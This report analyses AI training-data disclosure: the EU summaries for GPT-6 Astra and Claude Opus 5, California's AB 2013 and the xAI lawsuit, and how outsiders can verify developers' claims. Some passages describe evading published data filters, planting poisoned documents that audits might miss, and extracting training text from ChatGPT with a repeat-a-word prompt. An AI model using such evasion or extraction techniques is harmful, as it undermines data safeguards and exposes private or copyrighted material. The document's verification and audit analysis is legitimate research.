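### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. The summary names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but does not list the releases OpenAI used. Common Crawl has a public index, so a publisher who knew the releases could look up which of its pages were in them, but not whether OpenAI's filters had kept those pages.

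The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Anthropic does much the same for Claude Opus 5. It mentions technical documentation, open-source software, and reference, document-sharing and mathematics sites, and says it used addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. In August, AIAL found no provider that named the sites it crawled. A list of the sites Google crawled might have supplied the evidence of training that Advocate General Szpunar found lacking in Like Company's case.

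OpenAI gives the period of its own crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, which is hard to explain. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, and it introduced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023. The earlier material may be data that others collected and OpenAI later obtained, but then it might belong under a different heading. Anthropic's dates for ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026, do not have this problem.

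OpenAI is also less direct about licences. Asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticks "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No", and describes partnerships that may include access to archives. Anthropic answers "Yes", for text and images. OpenAI gives more information about synthetic data. It says it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as large language models, though the template requires the names of models on the market.

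The table shows what three kinds of reader can learn from the two documents.

| Reader | From OpenAI | From Anthropic | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder | Which crawler to block, and that OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy markets to exclude sites | Which crawler to block, and that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts" | Whether the developer used a particular site, book or picture |
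| Safety researcher | That OpenAI filtered for safety and used synthetic examples for safety training | That Anthropic filtered out illegal content | Whether a filter targeted weapons, how much it removed and how well it worked |
| Data protection officer | That OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and Codex, and filtered to reduce personal information | That Anthropic used chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it or sent feedback | Which personal data remains, and how a deletion request reaches the corpus |

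OpenAI mentions filtering for safety six times, for text, images, audio, video, public datasets and crawled pages. It never specifies what the filtering removes, which could be instructions for making weapons, sexual images, malicious code or all of these. OpenAI lists possible techniques under illegal content and leaves the optional box for other processing empty. Anthropic also leaves that box empty, and its summary doesn't mention filtering for safety or personal data, though this doesn't show that it did no such filtering.

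A data protection officer can learn more from a company's privacy documents. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, for example, lists the sources from which the company may obtain personal data for training. The Commission did not intend the summary to replace such notices.

The summaries add some detail to what developers disclosed before. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which described the sources in a few sentences: public web pages, data from third parties, contractors and users, and data generated by Anthropic. The summary for Opus 5 adds the size brackets, the name of a public dataset, the crawling dates and a mention of the physical texts. Readers who know about *Bartz v. Anthropic* may recognise the physical texts as the scanned books, but Anthropic gives no titles or quantities.

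### Other developers' summaries

AIAL's reviewers found different gaps in other companies' documents. Google published one document for a family of models, even where it had trained them differently, so a rightsholder can't tell which description applies to which model. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so site operators can't block them by name. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. xAI's answer on illegal content for Grok did not mention child abuse material, although the template lists it as content that providers should take measures against.

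AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received C and D+. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the data-processing part 90% for transparency, even though Anthropic's entire answer on illegal content is one sentence. The template requires very little, and the high score means that Anthropic supplied most of it.

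Smaller developers got the best grades, among them the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project. Tech Policy Press argues that if small teams can write good summaries without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about effort, since OpenAI could produce a list of domains from its crawler's logs. It is less convincing about commercial harm, because a developer that trains on openly available data gives competitors little by linking to it. Still, these summaries show that a provider that wants to can produce a useful document with the template.

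### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It covers systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, whether free or paid. The law sets no minimum size for developers and counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so it also covers a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the public.

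AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security, military or defence use that are available only to a federal body. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. xAI has challenged the law in court.

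The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items. Many developers must satisfy both California and the EU, so they may want to reuse their EU summary. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's EU summary with the twelve items.

| California's item | Does OpenAI's EU summary cover it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Partly: Common Crawl by name, the rest by type |
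| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Partly, in general remarks |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Yes, in very wide brackets |
| 4. Types of data points | Yes, in general terms |
| 5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data | No direct answer |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Unclear, because OpenAI ticks "Other" |
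| 7. Whether they include personal information | Only by implication, since OpenAI filters to "reduce" it |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Partly: quality and safety filtering, without detail |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | Partly: dates, but no notice about continuing collection |
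| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | No |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI would have to write new answers to at least items 5, 8 and 11. Item 5 would require it to state plainly whether the corpus contains copyrighted work, which the European template does not require. In other respects California requires less, since AB 2013 does not mention crawler names, opt-outs or a list of domains.

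Neither law requires developers to describe their safety filtering in a way that researchers could use. Item 9 comes closest, because it covers the purpose of any cleaning. A developer could answer it clearly, without revealing anything dangerous, by writing "we removed material that could help someone build a biological weapon", but could also claim to have answered it by writing "we filtered the data for quality and safety".

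The laws also treat the *Harbour Gazette* differently. California's item 1 covers the sources or owners of datasets and has no exception for licensed archives, so on a strict reading the developer would have to name the newspaper. The developer might argue that "regional news publishers" is enough for a high-level summary.

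## Confidentiality, and how outsiders can check a developer's claims

The European and Californian laws require developers to publish very little about how they choose and filter their data. Developers have three reasons not to publish more: rivals could copy their choices, rightsholders could sue, and attackers could learn how to get past their filters.

### Reasons for secrecy

xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed with the US Supreme Court in a case about drug prices, puts the commercial argument most strongly. xAI calls its training process the "secret sauce" behind its models. It argues that publishing the details would give its advantage to rivals and leave companies with less reason to invent better methods.

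Experiments on quality filters partly support this. DCLM-Baseline's developers had to train many models to find which examples worked best for training their classifier, and a rival who reads the result can skip those experiments.

Most of the commercial value of information about training data is in details that current laws do not clearly require developers to disclose. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, imagines a developer with a new rule of thumb for filtering data. The developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Many developers also use the same sources, such as Common Crawl, so naming them reveals little to competitors. Developers have a good commercial reason for keeping thresholds, mixing proportions and private collections secret, but a weak one for withholding the purpose of each filter.

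Developers have good reason to fear lawsuits. In early 2023 Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and authors who sued the company that July cited the paper. A developer that had used the same files and not disclosed it would have been harder to sue. Even a developer that expects to win has reason to be vague about its data, because US courts disagree about fair use and the damages can be very large.

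This explains why developers keep quiet, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept their secrecy, because secrecy protects unlawful copying at least as well as lawful copying. A legislature could encourage honest disclosure by reducing the damages for sources that a developer had named voluntarily.

Publishing a filter makes it easier to evade, because anyone with the classifier and its threshold could rewrite a page until it passed. For example, a page with only one term from the *Deep Ignorance* word list would have passed that filter. The danger is greatest for filters against spam and poisoning, because the people who write such text want it in the corpus, while most people who write about weapons don't have that aim. A developer can also publish a filter's error rates without publishing the filter. Knowing that a filter misses one document in five doesn't tell an attacker which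 documents it misses.

### Reasons for disclosure

Rightsholders correctly say that they cannot enforce their rights without knowing what a developer used, as Like Company's case against Google shows. High-level summaries solve little of this problem. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. She may learn from a summary under AB 2013, California's disclosure law, which dataset to check and when the developer collected its data. But she needs a searchable list of works, which the law does not expressly require.

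CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against CBRN misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without transparency about data. The first claim is too strong, because users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model on the missing text, and Anthropic decided that other safeguards suited its closed models better.

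Outsiders can test what a finished model appears to know without seeing its training data. If the model fails the test, however, they can't easily tell whether it never learned the answers or learned them and was then trained to hide them. The difference matters because fine-tuning usually brings back hidden answers much sooner than it teaches a model answers it never learned.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about the child abuse images in LAION-5B only because outside researchers could examine the dataset. This is a stronger argument for letting inspectors see the data than for summaries. LAION could have accurately summarized its dataset as captioned image links from Common Crawl without revealing the abuse images.

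### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. PPC Land (2026) describes the company's three constitutional claims:

- Trade secrets are property, and forcing a company to publish them takes that property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits.
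- The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and the law compels xAI to speak.
- The law is too vague to follow, because it does not define terms such as "dataset" and "data point".

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which it had to do to get the injunction.

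Bernal found the complaint too general about xAI's trade secrets. A company has to describe its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general industry knowledge. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not claim that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Courts can let a company file such details under seal, so xAI might have been able to provide them without making them public.

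The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Its outcome depends on which of three tests applies:

| Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and not unduly burdensome |

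Laws that force a company to tell the public something normally face strict scrutiny. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which receives less protection. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI products, much as other product information does. He relied on a 2025 decision about an Oregon law on drug prices. That decision came from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind him. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use information about training data.

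He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* goes too far in its headline, because Bernal did not decide whether the law is constitutional. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". His ruling left several questions open:

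- whether any of xAI's datasets or cleaning methods are in fact trade secrets, which he accepted was possible in principle;
- whether AB 2013 requires more disclosure than California needs to inform consumers;
- whether it covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else.

AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, though California enacted it only in September 2024. In Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, Hattingh considers this one of xAI's better points. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state and that companies are free to stay out, but a company can't go back and decide not to release a model in 2023. Still, Hattingh doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected a new industry to remain free of disclosure rules.

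Another unsettled question is how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries under the law, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts these summaries, xAI will struggle to show that complying would destroy its secrets. California's case is therefore easiest to win if the law requires very little disclosure.

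xAI appealed on 17 March. Nine days later it filed its Supreme Court brief, which attacks the Ninth Circuit decision that Bernal had relied on. It argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and that courts should not use a weaker test when a company has chosen to say nothing. Otherwise, it warns, states could demand Coca-Cola's formula or make Hermès explain who gets to buy its most coveted handbags. The warning is exaggerated, because a state would still have to show a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. But xAI is right that some buyer would find almost any fact about a product useful, so a court needs another way to limit what states can demand.

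Several groups supported California in July. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), LASST compares AB 2013 to a requirement for ingredient labels and asks the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The comparison explains why such laws are common, but it makes the summaries sound more informative than they are. OpenAI's European summary mostly lists types of website, which is less specific than the list of ingredients on a food label.

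*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the three appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position at the hearing on 18 November 2026. The judges cited recent decisions by their court that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no published decision in the appeal as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a win for California would not by itself end the case.

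### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023, measures how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twenty of the indicators concern training data. For example, a company can earn one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data and another for explaining how it carries out each step of its data processing.

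Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people separately scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Area | Indicators | Average score | Share of maximum |
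|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as data and computing | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use and effects | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Midjourney and Mistral met none of the 34 input indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three. Twenty of the indicators cover data, so each of these companies met no more than three of those 20. IBM met all 34, including one for giving an outside party direct access to the training data.

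Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high on transparency about inputs as the rest. One likely reason is that business customers ask where the data came from, since they might face lawsuits over a model's output. The result suggests that a company can disclose a lot and still sell AI. A frontier developer might still lose something by disclosing as much, since IBM's models compete less on capability.

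The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two editions are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made several others stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text.

There is better evidence that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. But the researchers compiled the index before AB 2013 took effect and before OpenAI and Anthropic published the European summaries for their current models.

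### Checking claims without publishing the corpus

The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether it is true or whether its filters work. Outsiders have five main ways to check a developer's claims while most of the corpus stays private:

| Method | What it can establish | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | What the developer has told a regulator | Chinese providers file self-assessments, and the EU can request documentation |
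| Audit of the corpus | A filter's error rates, and whether the developer followed its policy | No published example |
| Inspection in a lawsuit | Whether particular works are in the stored data | OpenAI, from 2024 |
| Search tool | Whether a passage is in the corpus | No public tool, only tools for open corpora |
| Statistical tests | Whether a model has memorised a text | Researchers have extracted text from several commercial models |

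### Regulators and auditors

Confidential filing deals with most of the commercial objection. EU authorities must protect trade secrets in the documents they receive, and Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest. SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers, makes a similar compromise. Sokhansanj explains that it lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

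The weakness of a confidential filing is that the developer writes it. A regulator who only reads the filing learns what the company claims and whether that is consistent with its other statements. The filing becomes more useful if a leak or a lawsuit later contradicts it, because the regulator can then punish the company for making a misleading statement. It doesn't help a photographer who wants to know whether a particular picture was used, unless the regulator passes on the answer.

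An auditor with access to the corpus can draw samples and measure a filter's errors independently. Precision is fairly easy to estimate from the removed documents, but recall is much harder when the target is rare. In the earlier example of a weapons filter, 500 hazardous documents remained among about 990 million. An auditor sampling at random would have to read nearly two million documents, on average, to find one of them.

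Inserting test documents into the pipeline is more practical. The auditor could write 300 harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones in vocabulary and style. If the filter catches 285, its recall on them is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The result is reliable only to the extent that the test documents resemble real hazardous ones, so the auditor should also run a different classifier over the corpus and read the documents it scores highest.

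The developer could also show the auditor a cleaner corpus than the one it used. To prevent this, it can give the auditor a hash of the complete corpus before training begins. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but a different corpus would have a different hash, so the auditor could detect a later substitution. The hash still doesn't prove that the developer trained on that corpus.

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check a developer's claims about what data a model was trained on. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training. The auditor picks some intervals between copies, repeats the training for those intervals on the declared data, and checks whether the resulting weights are nearly the same. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers identically.

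Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer used undeclared data in 1% of them. Repeating 300 random intervals gives the auditor a 95% chance of checking at least one of those:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

This takes 3% of the original computation, or $3 million for a run that cost $100 million. If the developer used undeclared data in only one interval, the auditor would have a 3% chance of checking it. Such an audit can therefore reveal a large secret source but could easily miss a few hundred planted documents.

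### Inspection in lawsuits

Lawsuits have given outsiders their closest look at frontier training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors examine its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. It gave The New York Times and other newspapers two virtual machines (isolated computing environments) where they could search the data for their articles.

The newspapers' lawyers and experts reported spending more than 150 hours on the search in November 2024 alone. They also said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one machine, and that the recovered files had lost their names and folders. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. Another weakness of this method is that the developer knows far more about the data and the tools than the inspectors do, as the later dispute over whether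 OpenAI hid its ability to search the data shows.

Inspection can still produce strong evidence, including internal messages that explain why a developer took certain files. The lawsuit against Anthropic revealed in detail how the company had acquired pirated books. But only people who can afford to sue get this access, and confidentiality orders often prevent them from sharing what they found.

### Search tools

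The illustrator or the newspaper could get an answer without a lawsuit by using a search tool. The Allen Institute for AI offers one, OLMoTrace, for its Olmo models. It takes a passage that a model has written and finds exact matches in the model's training text within seconds. Its index, infini-gram, needs about 7 bytes per token, so an index of 10 trillion tokens would fill about 70 terabytes, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

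A closed developer could let verified rightsholders submit passages of, say, 50 words and tell them only whether each one is in the corpus. It would have to limit the number of searches, or a rival could run millions to map the corpus. A match might come from a quotation on another site, and a failed search might mean only that the developer's copy had different punctuation. Rightsholders would also have to trust the answers unless an auditor checked that the tool covered every corpus used for the model.

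### Statistical tests

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's help, but the results are often weak. In a membership test, they measure the probability the model assigns to a text. Models usually predict text they trained on a little better than other text, so a surprisingly high probability suggests that the text was in the training data.

In 2024 Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on open models with up to 12 billion weights, and most did barely better than guessing. A model trained on a document only once, among billions of others, retains little trace of it. Some earlier tests had looked better because they compared old articles from the corpus with articles published after training, so they could succeed just from differences in the articles' age. Many commercial developers also don't let users see the probabilities that the tests require.

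Writers can get more reliable evidence by planting a marker in advance. Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 random sentences, publishes one chosen at random on her website, and keeps the other 999 secret. If a later model assigns the published sentence a higher probability than any of the others, a model that had not been trained on that sentence would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this result.

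Getting the model to memorize the sentence is difficult. Meeus and colleagues planted similar sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. With longer sequences repeated 1,000 times, their test distinguished a planted sequence from an unused one about three times in four. Deduplication might remove most of those copies before training.

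The clearest evidence that a text was in the training data is the model reproducing a long passage of it word for word. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting most of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

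A failed extraction doesn't show that a text was absent from the corpus, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. These tests therefore can't confirm that a developer removed all its weapons material or a particular person's medical records. A successful extraction also doesn't show whether the developer used a scan of a bought book or a pirated file, a distinction that was central to the copyright case Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.
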